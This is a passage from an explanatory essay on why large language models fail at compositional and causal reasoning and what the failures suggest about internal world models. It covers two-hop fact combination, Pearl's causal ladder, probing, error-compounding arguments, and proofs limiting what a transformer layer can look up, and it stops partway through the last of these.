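# Compositional reasoning failures in large language models and what they imply for internal world models

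## What combining sub-results means, and what counts as an internal world model

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can answer many questions that require several steps, but their performance is uneven. A model may answer each part of a question correctly and still get the whole wrong, and rewording a question about cause and effect can change the model's answer even when the problem stays the same. Researchers disagree about what causes these failures and what they show about the network's internals, especially whether it has an internal world model. An internal world model is a structure that represents the states and rules of a situation and that the network uses to produce its answers.

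The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. One of its examples of instability is a model giving different answers to logically equivalent prompts because the phrasing differs. Such a rewording is a structure-preserving perturbation, which changes the words of a question but not its logical or causal structure, and so not its correct answer. A model that never combines two facts may have a quite different defect from one that combines them under only one phrasing.

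### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Each run of the network is called a forward pass. The input goes through a fixed number of layers in order, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Within a single pass, no layer can send its result back to an earlier one, so the number of successive steps available for one token is limited, however hard the question is.

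A chain of thought gets around that limit because the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each new forward pass takes the text written so far as input. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach good results. In latent reasoning, by contrast, the network combines steps internally and writes only the answer.

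### Two facts and a bridge

Compositional reasoning means reaching an answer by combining the results of smaller steps according to a rule. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give a small example: who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*? The answer needs two facts. John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The question never names Lennon, yet he is the item through which the two facts connect, and researchers call him the bridge. A question of this form is a two-hop question. The rule of combination is to feed the result of one lookup into the next:

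spouse(performer(*Imagine*)) = spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono.

The rule for combining sub-results varies between problems. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) deliberately define compositionality loosely. It exists whenever one quantity is a function of two or more others, and the function may be addition, multiplication or anything else.

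A model can get the *Imagine* question wrong in two ways. If it names Paul McCartney as the song's performer, it lacks a fact, and its error is not evidence about its ability to combine facts. If it names Lennon when asked for the performer and Ono when asked for Lennon's spouse, but still fails the joined question, it has both facts and has not combined them. A fair test therefore includes both sub-questions as well as the joined question. To exclude errors caused by missing facts, the compositionality gap counts only multi-step questions whose sub-questions the model answers correctly, and measures the share of these that it gets wrong.

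A correct answer does not prove that a model combined two facts. A sentence in the training text may link Ono directly to *Imagine*, and a model could repeat that link without identifying Lennon as the intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues removed that possibility by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. For example, they trained a model that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined question when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. This separates a failure to combine facts from a failure to recall them. It does not establish a general inability, because the same study found that models could combine invented facts that had appeared together in one training document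 or in the prompt.

Latent joining can fail at either hop. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to test separately whether the network internally recalls Stevie Wonder, the bridge, and whether it uses that recall to retrieve his mother. The second hop depends on the order of the layers. If a network stores the fact about the singer in its twentieth layer and the fact about the mother in its tenth, the pass produces the bridge only after the layer that could have used it. Once the model writes "Stevie Wonder" as text, the next pass starts with the name in its input. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) conjectures that chains of thought help so much because the written name gives the second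 lookup a clear representation of the bridge from the early layers on.

Correctness also differs from consistency, as Maasch and colleagues illustrate with a path from X through Y to Z. The first leg costs 1.5 and the second 2.0. An examiner can ask for the cost from X to Z or for the sum of the two legs, and both answers should be 3.5. A model that answers 4 both times is wrong but consistent, and it may be working from one mistaken map. If it gives 3.5 for one question and 4 for the other, no single set of costs could yield both.

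### Seeing, doing and asking what would have happened

Causal questions add a complication, because the same words can ask for different quantities. A causal graph keeps them apart. It is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses, has three variables. A drop in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer fall, and it also brings a storm:

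barometer ← air pressure → storm

No arrow runs from the barometer to the storm. The two go together only because they share a cause.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, often pictured as rungs of a ladder: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). An example with invented numbers shows how much they differ. Suppose pressure drops on 20% of days, a storm follows on 80% of those days and occurs on 10% of the others, and the barometer falls exactly when the pressure drops.

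| Rung | Question | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The barometer has fallen. Will there be a storm? | 0.80 |
| Doing | Someone forces the mercury down. Will there be a storm? | 0.24 |
| Imagining | The barometer fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if someone had held the mercury up? | 1 |

Pearl writes seeing as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. A fallen barometer is good evidence of low pressure, which explains the 0.80.

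He writes doing as P(y | do(x)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal relations alone. On the graph, it erases the arrows that point into the variable. Once somebody pushes the mercury down by hand, its level no longer gives any information about the pressure, and the chance of a storm is the same as on any day: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

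Imagining what would have happened otherwise starts from what actually happened. In this case, the pressure had dropped and a storm came. The barometer played no part in causing the storm, so the storm would still have come if someone had held the mercury up.

Information from a lower rung does not in general settle questions on a higher one. In a rival graph, pressure moves the barometer and the barometer causes the storm. With the same numbers, this graph generates the same daily records of all three variables as the original, so no quantity of weather records can distinguish the two. But under the rival graph, forcing the mercury down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.80. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that data from one rung almost always leave the higher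 rungs undetermined.

Pearl concluded in 2018 that learning machines, which fit patterns in observed data, were stuck on the lowest rung. The implication for language models is less clear, because their training text is more than a record of passive observation. It includes reports of experiments and statements of what causes what. Bareinboim and colleagues also show that partial knowledge of the mechanisms, such as a causal graph, can let a reasoner answer some questions about interventions from observational data. A test question that spells out the graph supplies that knowledge, so the theorem does not rule out a correct answer. Only experiments can show whether a given model uses that knowledge.

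### Three senses of "internal world model"

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and each calls for its own test.

The first sense concerns the network's activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", treat a network as two stages, one that turns input into activations and another that turns activations into output. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the text or image through which the network receives it, and f₁ the first stage. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g recovers from them a simplified description φ(w) of that state:

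g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

For a robot vacuum cleaner, w might be a real living room and φ(w) the robot's position on a floor plan. Researchers call the fitted function g a probe, and they usually keep it linear because a complicated enough g could compute φ(w) itself rather than read it from the model's activations. Li and colleagues also want to rule out that an equally simple function could extract φ(w) from the raw input. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain rough geographic information that a linear function can extract, so a map of the world in a model's activations is not necessarily something the network computed.

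A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the second stage uses it, since the state could sit in a part of the activations that the rest of the network ignores. The test for this sense therefore also requires altering the representation and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar evidence for Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where changes to the internal board systematically alter the predicted moves. The edit has to be selective, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers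 for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses, because an edit that damages unrelated information would also change the output. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies this two-part sense to language models, requiring both that the property be recoverable and that it contribute causally to predictions.

A second sense of "world model" depends only on behaviour. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street grid. A model recovers such a world if, after any valid history, the continuations it can produce are exactly those the rules allow. It must therefore allow the same continuations after any two histories that end in the same state. Testing this requires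 many sequences and a known set of rules, but not access to the network's internals.

A system can have a world model in either of these senses without having one in the other. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. It would behave perfectly, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues found roughly the converse in networks they trained on the turn-by-turn directions of New York taxi rides. The activations appeared to encode the taxi's location, but the street map implied by the networks' outputs bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

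In the third sense, a world model is a causal model that can be used to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Li and colleagues call this "a very strong meaning" and deliberately use a weaker one. Kori and Russo (2026) adopt the stronger standard in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, arguing that a useful world model must capture the interactions that drive a system, not merely generate plausible output. The test for this sense uses questions about interventions and counterfactuals for which the associational answer is wrong. A model that answers 0.80 to the question about forcing the mercury down fails this test, even if its forecasts are good.

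Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A system whose answers break under small rewordings does not clearly meet this condition, so the theorem does not establish that it has such a model. Being able to describe a system's behaviour as if it had a world model is not enough to show that it has one either. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that it may be possible to fit a world model and a set of preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random.

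Much of the dispute over language models comes from testing a claim about one sense of "world model" with evidence suited to another. A wrong answer to a reworded question is direct evidence against a claim about behaviour, but weaker evidence against a claim about activations, because a network can use a representation for some outputs and still produce many others by cruder means. Li and colleagues interpret the evidence on the Othello network this way, as a world model alongside a variety of brittle heuristics. They also speculate that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a local world model, which operates in some contexts but not others. Conversely, a successful probe does not show that a model will follow the rules of a task or predict the effect of an intervention.

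There are three competing explanations for these failures. On the pattern-matching view, models answer by matching a question's wording or form to similar training text, and they fail when the similarity is misleading. On the limited-computation view, models have the facts and a way to combine them, but their fixed number of layers allows too few successive steps to finish. On the partial-models view, models represent the states and rules of a situation, but in fragments that hold in some contexts and contradict one another in others.

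## The view that models match patterns

On the pattern-matching view, a language model does more than memorise answers. It may solve a new problem by combining steps that each appeared many times in its training text, but it lacks the general rule it would need to solve a problem whose steps are unfamiliar. Uneven performance is easy to explain on this view, because success depends less on how hard a problem is for a person than on how much of it resembles the training data.

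In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a detailed experimental case for this view. They proposed two hypotheses about transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. The first is that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching them to paths of computation seen in training. The second is that early errors compound, so that transformers eventually fail on long problems of an unfamiliar kind. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A system with a perfectly general rule would still accumulate errors if it sometimes misapplied the rule, and a reliable pattern matcher with a large enough store of fragments might make very few errors.

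### A multiplication drawn as a graph

Testing the first hypothesis requires a way to cut a problem into pieces and count how often each piece occurred in training. Dziri and colleagues do this by drawing the problem as a computation graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows run into it from the values that produced it. One of their examples is 7 × 49, worked by the method that schools teach:

| Layer | Operation | Values |
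|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the digits | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | Multiply single digits | 7 × 9 = 63; 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | Split 63 into a digit to write and a digit to carry | 3; 6 |
| 3 | Add the carried digit | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | Split 34 in the same way | 4; 3 |
| 5 | Join the digits | 343 |

These are layers of the problem, not of the network. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from the digits of the question, and the highest layer is the problem's reasoning depth, here 5. Dividing the number of nodes by the depth gives the average parallelism, a rough measure of how many values the solver must handle side by side. As drawn above, the graph has 11 nodes, so its average parallelism is 2.2. Making both numbers two digits long adds a second row of work. For 37 × 49, the solver must also compute 3 × 49 = 147, shift it one place to get 1,470, and add 343 to reach 1,813.

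They applied the same treatment to two other tasks. One is a logic puzzle in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where, with which car and which favourite sport. Its size is the number of houses times the number of attributes. The other asks for the numbers in a list that have the highest sum, when no two of them may be neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the answer is 3 and 5. A short method works from the right-hand end, storing at each position i the best total obtainable from there on:

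best(i) = max(best(i+1), a(i) + best(i+2), 0),

where a(i) is the number at that position. The solver either skips the number or takes it and skips its neighbour. In the example the stored totals, from right to left, are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Programmers call this technique dynamic programming.

### Accuracy by problem size

On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. On multiplication of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 59%. Adding solved examples to the prompt changed little. Examples with the steps written out, which Dziri and colleagues call scratchpads, raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but this gain disappeared as the problems grew.

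To test whether the models had been trained on too little multiplication, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in this training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on scratchpads gave the same pattern. They also kept training on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, because networks sometimes start to generalise late, which is called grokking. After 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, accuracy on larger problems had not improved. To test whether the cause was how GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, they trained a smaller network, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems.

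The scratchpad result is the most useful for choosing between explanations. Writing out steps gets around the limit of a single forward pass, so failure even with a scratchpad makes a shortage of layers a less natural explanation and the lack of a general rule a more natural one.

Dziri and colleagues ran their tests between January and May 2023, so their scores do not describe models in use in 2026. Later reviews do not supply current scores either. Song and colleagues' discussion of arithmetic relies mostly on studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that accuracy falls quickly as the numbers get longer. They add that research on what networks can calculate unaided has become less prominent as giving models external tools has become more common. Tools make it harder to judge unaided ability from ordinary use, since a current system that multiplies correctly may have used a calculator or a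 short program. New tests are needed to show whether current models can do long multiplication unaided, and the case for pattern matching has to rest on how the 2023 models succeeded and failed.

### Where the right answers come from

Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full sub-graph leading to each value in a model's working had appeared in the training problems. In multiplication and the list task, these sub-graphs appeared much more often in training when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that models reduce multi-step reasoning to matching familiar sub-graphs.

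This is the most direct evidence for the view, but it is a correlation. A network that had learned a general procedure imperfectly would also do best on the combinations it had practised most, just as a pupil who understands multiplication may still be surer of 5 × 5 than of 7 × 8. The count cannot distinguish such a network from one that matches patterns. The models' activations might have shown which procedure was running, but the researchers did not have access to them.

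Their analysis of partly correct answers is more specific. Some digits of a product are easy to guess without doing the multiplication. They measured this with relative information gain, the share of uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears once one knows some input digits X:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The last digit of 37 × 49 must be 3, because 7 × 9 ends in 3, so knowing the last digits of both factors removes all uncertainty and the score is 1. The first digits of the two factors give a score of about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. The last digits give only about 0.1 for the second-last digit, where carrying begins to matter. A model that relied on such regularities should get the ends of the product right more often than the whole, and the tested models did. They also tended to get the order of magnitude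 and the number of trailing zeros right in products that were otherwise wrong.

Later findings fit this account less well. Song and colleagues cite work in which models had trouble with the middle digits, as expected, but also work in which they failed on the last digit and succeeded on the first. Based on information gain, the last digit should be easier than the first. Models may well be taking shortcuts in both cases, but the statistics of a task evidently do not determine which shortcut a given model learns.

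The errors also differ in how they arise. Suppose a model computing 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 64. This is a local error, a wrong step from correct inputs. If the model then takes 4 as the last digit of 64, it makes a propagation error, a correct step from a wrong value. If it finally writes 343 even though its own digits give 344, it makes what Dziri and colleagues call a restoration error, a correct value reached by an incorrect computation.

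"Faith and Fate" reports that propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, and takes this to mean that models can perform single steps but cannot combine them. The counts don't establish this, because one mistake near the start of a deep computation graph spoils every value that depends on it. Even a person who understood the method perfectly could make one early mistake and produce one local error followed by many propagation errors.

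The restoration errors are more informative. When GPT-3, trained on scratchpads, correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size it had not trained on, its written working contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. Those answers therefore cannot have come entirely from the written working. The researchers suspect that the models had seen many of the questions with their answers in the original training data, where intermediate steps are rarer. Restoration errors were also common in the puzzle and list tasks.

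### How small errors accumulate

The second hypothesis needs no claim about what a network has learned. Let e be the chance of an error at any one step, and suppose that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that the first step is right is 1 − e. The chance that the first two are both right is (1 − e)², and the chance that all n are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps comes out right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

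| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A wrong step does not always spoil the final answer, because two different sets of intermediate results can happen to give the same output. Dziri and colleagues allow for this with a small collision probability c. The answer is then right if every step was right, or if some step was wrong and a collision rescued it, so its probability is at most

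(1 − e)ⁿ + c[1 − (1 − e)ⁿ].

As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the bound falls toward c. They conclude that, for any error rate above zero, transformers will fail quickly on long compositional problems.

The argument is mathematically sound. An imperfect solver that never corrects itself will fail if the chain is long enough, but as the table shows, how long depends on the error rate, so the argument alone doesn't establish whether it takes 50 steps or 50,000. Success drops to one half after roughly 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 690 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows chains ten times as long.

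This argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose a model has learned a method that works on 99 problems in 100 and fails at every step on the remaining one. Its average error per step is again 1%, but it solves 99% of the problems, however long they are. Real errors probably lie between these extremes.

The more important reply concerns correction. A model that writes out its steps can reread them, recompute a doubtful value and replace it, and then an error at step 12 need not survive to step 100. *Faith and Fate* itself contains the quantity on which this reply depends. For a chain in which each step takes the previous result as input, let sₙ be the chance of having the right value after n steps. There are two ways to be right at step n: the previous value was right and the model made no new error, or the previous value was wrong and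 it recovered. If c now stands for the highest chance of recovery, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

In the long run this bound settles at c/(c + e). With no recovery it goes to zero, as before. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, it levels off at about 91%, however long the problem gets. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is far smaller than e, because they count only recovery by luck, and a wrong input seldom leads by accident to the right output. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its earlier steps. For a model that does, c depends on how often it notices a mistake and how often it changes something that was right, and both rates have to be measured. Dziri and colleagues also recommend methods that let a model refine its output repeatedly. Their disagreement with the reply is therefore over how well models recover, which the training of reasoning models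 has since changed.

The decay argument is still in use. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* as pⁿ, where p is the chance of staying on a valid path at each token. They attribute the errors to the training objective, arguing that text prediction does not force a network to keep a consistent state that it could check its output against. A language model learns to predict text, which is a partial record of events, whereas a world model in their sense learns how actions change one state into the next. They grant that networks contain some representations of states, but call them fragile.

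The test is a new two-player game called FLUX. Players start with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and take turns doubling one number or halving it and rounding down. A number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins when a single number is left, and the Amplifier wins when the total passes 20. If neither has won after 15 moves, the length of the row decides the winner. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by 2026, won about 11% of their games against agents that had learned the game in a simulator. The agents won 79%, and invalid moves accounted for the rest. The language models lost track of the running total and tried to change numbers that had already disappeared.

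This supports the claim that those models tracked the game poorly, but not much more. The opponents had practised for 30,000 games and the language models for none. The opponents learned how good each move is in some 3,000 positions, which is closer to a lookup table than to a model of the rules. The game also favours the Amplifier. The Shrinker never won when two trained agents met, so the language models' defeats as Shrinker are weak evidence of poor tracking. Their defeats as Amplifier are stronger evidence, because a simple program that looked one move ahead won every game in that role against the trained Shrinker, while the language models won between 10% and 16%. Alaswad and colleagues call FLUX an illustration and deny that it proves an inherent limit of text prediction.

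### Learning to combine known operations

If networks learned general operations and reused them, a network that had mastered the parts of a task should need little practice to learn the whole. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested this in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) by training a network with the architecture of Meta's open model LLaMA on artificial word tasks.

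In the PEN task, the solver follows a trail through a sequence of letter strings. In "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", it starts at "ab", jumps to "ab4fq" because that string begins with the last two characters of "ab", and then looks for a string beginning with "fq". At each string on the trail, it must output the right-hand neighbour. False trails among the neighbours make the task harder. Every operation in PEN also appears in simpler sub-tasks, such as copying a sequence, copying it in reverse, or following the trail without the neighbours.

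The 150-million-parameter network learned all the sub-tasks perfectly. It needed about a million examples to learn PEN alongside them, roughly ten times as many as all the sub-tasks together required. Training on the sub-tasks gave it no significant advantage over training on PEN alone. The same held for a second trail-following task and for two tasks that Thomm and colleagues took from *Faith and Fate*, multiplication and the list problem. For comparison, they built a small search program with 121 adjustable settings and gave it the sub-tasks as ready-made operations. It learned PEN from a single example, but it only had to find the order of the operations.

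The experiment is better evidence of how networks learn than of what they have learned by the end of training. Given enough examples, the network did master PEN. Thomm and colleagues also found that a network trained only on PEN learned one of the sub-tasks faster afterwards, so they suggest that the solution may be partly compositional even where the learning process was not. The outcome also depends on the training signal. A smaller network of 28 million parameters, trained additionally to produce intermediate results partway through its layers, learned PEN from 300,000 examples. The larger network, without that additional training, scored zero with the same amount of data. Results from a network trained only on letter strings may also be a poor guide to how a model trained on much of the internet behaves.

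They therefore tried large pretrained models too. GPT-4 scored 0% on PEN when it answered in text, even with a description of the task and examples that spelled out every step. When they let GPT-4 write and run code instead, it often failed to find its own mistakes. In the 20 attempts they read closely, it never ran its program on the solved example in the prompt, which would have exposed the error. A low rate of recovery from errors was a fair assumption for GPT-4. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 70% with a description of the task and a chain of thought, though it could not work out the task from examples alone. This is only one task, but the improvement is large for a single generation of models, and the problem is of the kind that models should be unable to solve if the pattern-matching view is right.

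### Reciting causal facts

With causal questions, the worry is that a model gives the right answer because somebody wrote it down in the text it was trained on. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Causal Parrots* with the fact that air gets colder with altitude. A person can learn this by measuring the temperature on many mountains and working out which variable drives the other, or by reading it in Wikipedia. Either way the person can state the fact, but they count only the first as understanding.

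The second route gets a language model around the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because a network can learn written statements about interventions as ordinary regularities in its data. Zečević and colleagues call this the correlation of causal facts. They formalize it with structural causal models, which add an equation for each variable to a causal graph. They call one of these models "meta" if it has variables that are causal facts about another model. Observing the meta model is then enough to answer questions about interventions in the other model.

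Their example is the correlation across countries between eating chocolate and winning Nobel prizes, which they explain by national wealth:

chocolate ← wealth → Nobel prizes

In a simplified version, three fair coins decide whether a country is rich and whether each of two other conditions holds. Chocolate consumption is high when the country is rich and the first condition holds, and the number of prizes is high when it is rich and the second holds. All countries that eat a lot of chocolate are rich, and half of them have many prizes, so seeing that a country eats a lot of chocolate puts its chance of many prizes at 1/2. Forcing a country to eat a lot of chocolate does not change its wealth, so its chance stays at the ordinary rate of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The consumption and prize figures alone are not enough to tell which answer applies, but a person who has read that wealth explains both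 can tell without studying any countries.

They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. Proving this would require finding the relevant facts in the training data and showing that repeating them minimises that error. They consider both steps close to infeasible, so they test only how well models answer causal questions.

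Models of the GPT-3 generation did badly on 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) 50%, and Meta's OPT 20%. Always answering yes would have scored 75%. GPT-3 also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but it got the question right when the prompt added that this is what most people say and asked for the reality. The added text contains no information about weights, but it resembles the way people write about trick questions, and a model that matches text would respond to that resemblance.

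GPT-4 answered all 20 chain questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues warn that an earlier version of their questions was public and may have entered its training data. Their warning does not cover the six questions they asked about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 got all six right, and GPT-3 got none. GPT-4 could not have learned what a Quab causes from any text. A defender of the conjecture can answer that GPT-4 reproduced the form of the inference and filled in the names from the prompt. That is possible, but a pattern that accepts any names and gives the right conclusion is hard to distinguish from a rule, at least for chains this short.

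Reciting facts also doesn't prove that a language model lacks a causal model. Most people learned at school how altitude affects temperature and have never taken the measurements, and Zečević and colleagues concede that the source of a causal fact doesn't matter for answering a question. Reciting and modelling should give different results when the stored sentence no longer fits, for instance when an examiner renames the variables or describes a system that nobody has written about. Zečević and colleagues found GPT-4 no better than its predecessors at recovering known causal graphs, so it was unreliable even at a task that required only recalling facts.

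### From matched patterns to "cannot reason"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws the broadest conclusion. He has argued since at least 2012 that deep learning lacks ways of representing causal relationships and has "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he presents the survey by Song and colleagues as confirmation that even systems sold as reasoning models have the same defect, and as a reason to look for alternatives to language models. He discloses that Noah Goodman, a co-author of the survey, worked with him at his first company.

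The survey does contain much that supports his case. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, a failure known as the reversal curse. A network that had only learned which words follow which would fail in this way, because it would not have stored the fact as a relation that can be read in both directions. Song and colleagues also report that models which solve two mathematical problems separately can fail when the problems are combined, and they trace some weaknesses to a training objective that favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning.

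But they state at the outset that they do not aim to settle whether language models reason in a human-like way. Their survey collects failures, so it cannot show how often models succeed or how quickly a given failure is disappearing. They also do not offer a single cause. For the reversal curse, they point to training that runs in only one direction, and note that BERT, which is trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, does not show it. For failures of composition, they cite work that found faulty components in the middle layers and repaired them by editing. They report both the finding that reasoning models collapse on large puzzles and a critic's objection to the experiment. Marcus may be right about what these failures imply, but the survey does not draw his conclusion.

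His conclusion also needs the premise that a system which matches patterns is not reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) disputes a related premise, that reasoning requires a world model. It argues that this premise confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs, since mathematics and logic puzzles supply all their rules in the question. On that account, showing that a model lacks a world model would not show that it cannot reason, or vice versa.

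The other difficulty for this view is that people make similar errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday causal questions. In one, the soup is on the table, somebody turns on the stove, and the respondent must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models often chose "warmer", although both did well when the soup was on the stove. Both were also better at giving the direction of Chicago after a person turns around than the direction of a painting, though turning around changes neither. People's accuracy averaged 71%. A second group tended to repeat its mistakes when it saw the same questions again, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors.

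Across question categories, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the performance of gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them best. Studdiford and Lupyan then found neurons that responded to the particular content of a question and neurons that responded to its causal structure. They disturbed each kind and found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the resemblance to people.

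If that is right, sensitivity to wording alone cannot separate models from human reasoners. However, the result also complicates the pattern-matching view, because "pattern" here includes knowledge at many levels of abstraction, and the networks did encode the abstract structure that is absent according to cruder versions of the view. The experiment measured what makes a model err as people do, not what makes it answer correctly. gemma-4-12b averaged 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human participants, and their answers resembled human ones less.

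## The view that models run out of computation

On the limited-computation view, language models have the facts and the rule that joins them, but fail because a forward pass has too few layers to apply the rule. Similarly, someone who knows long multiplication may get 37 × 49 wrong without pen and paper because she forgets that 7 × 49 is 343 while working out that 30 × 49 is 1,470. This view predicts errors on problems that need many successive steps, even if each step is familiar, whereas the pattern-matching view predicts errors on unfamiliar problems.

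This view rests partly on mathematical proofs that a network of a given size cannot perform certain tasks, however it is trained. How much these proofs explain depends on the conditions they assume.

### What a single layer can look up

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on the simplest case of composition, joining two facts. The prompt has three parts. The first lists the values of a function g, such as each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"). The second lists the values of a function f, such as each person's profession ("Helen is a doctor"). The third asks for the profession of John's mother, which is f(g(John)). Each list has n entries, and the model must give its answer at the token "John" in the question.

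A transformer layer gathers information through attention heads that work side by side. For a given token, each head assigns a positive weight w to every token in the prompt and averages their contents v:

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ).

Each attention weight depends only on the token that gathers the information and the token that supplies it. In the first layer, the token "John" contains no information about Helen. A head can put a high weight on the sentence about John's mother, but it can't use the token "John" to pick out the sentence about Helen's profession.

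To turn this into a proof, Peng and colleagues imagine three people who each hold part of the prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. All three know that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know which name Xavier will need, so her message must let him look up any profession on her list. Each of her n entries can take n values, which makes nⁿ possible lists, and telling them all apart takes

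log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits.

If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message. These lists differ in some entry, and if that entry is Helen's, Xavier cannot know the answer.

Faye's message stands for what the layer can carry. Both sums in a head's average split according to who holds the tokens, so Faye can add up her own share and send only the totals. For each head, these are d numbers for the top sum and one for the bottom, where d is the head's output dimension (Peng and colleagues call it the embedding dimension). With H heads and p bits of precision per number, she sends H(d+1)p bits. If the layer could answer every such question, so could Xavier. The layer must therefore fail on some of them whenever

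H(d+1)p < n log₂ n.

The chance of a wrong answer on random lists is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d+1)p.

Suppose a layer has 12 heads, each with 64 output numbers of 16 bits. Faye's message is then 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits long.

| Entries in each list (n) | Bits needed (n log₂ n) | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10,240 | none |
| 2,048 | 22,528 | 15% |
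| 4,096 | 49,152 | 25% |
| 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 33% |

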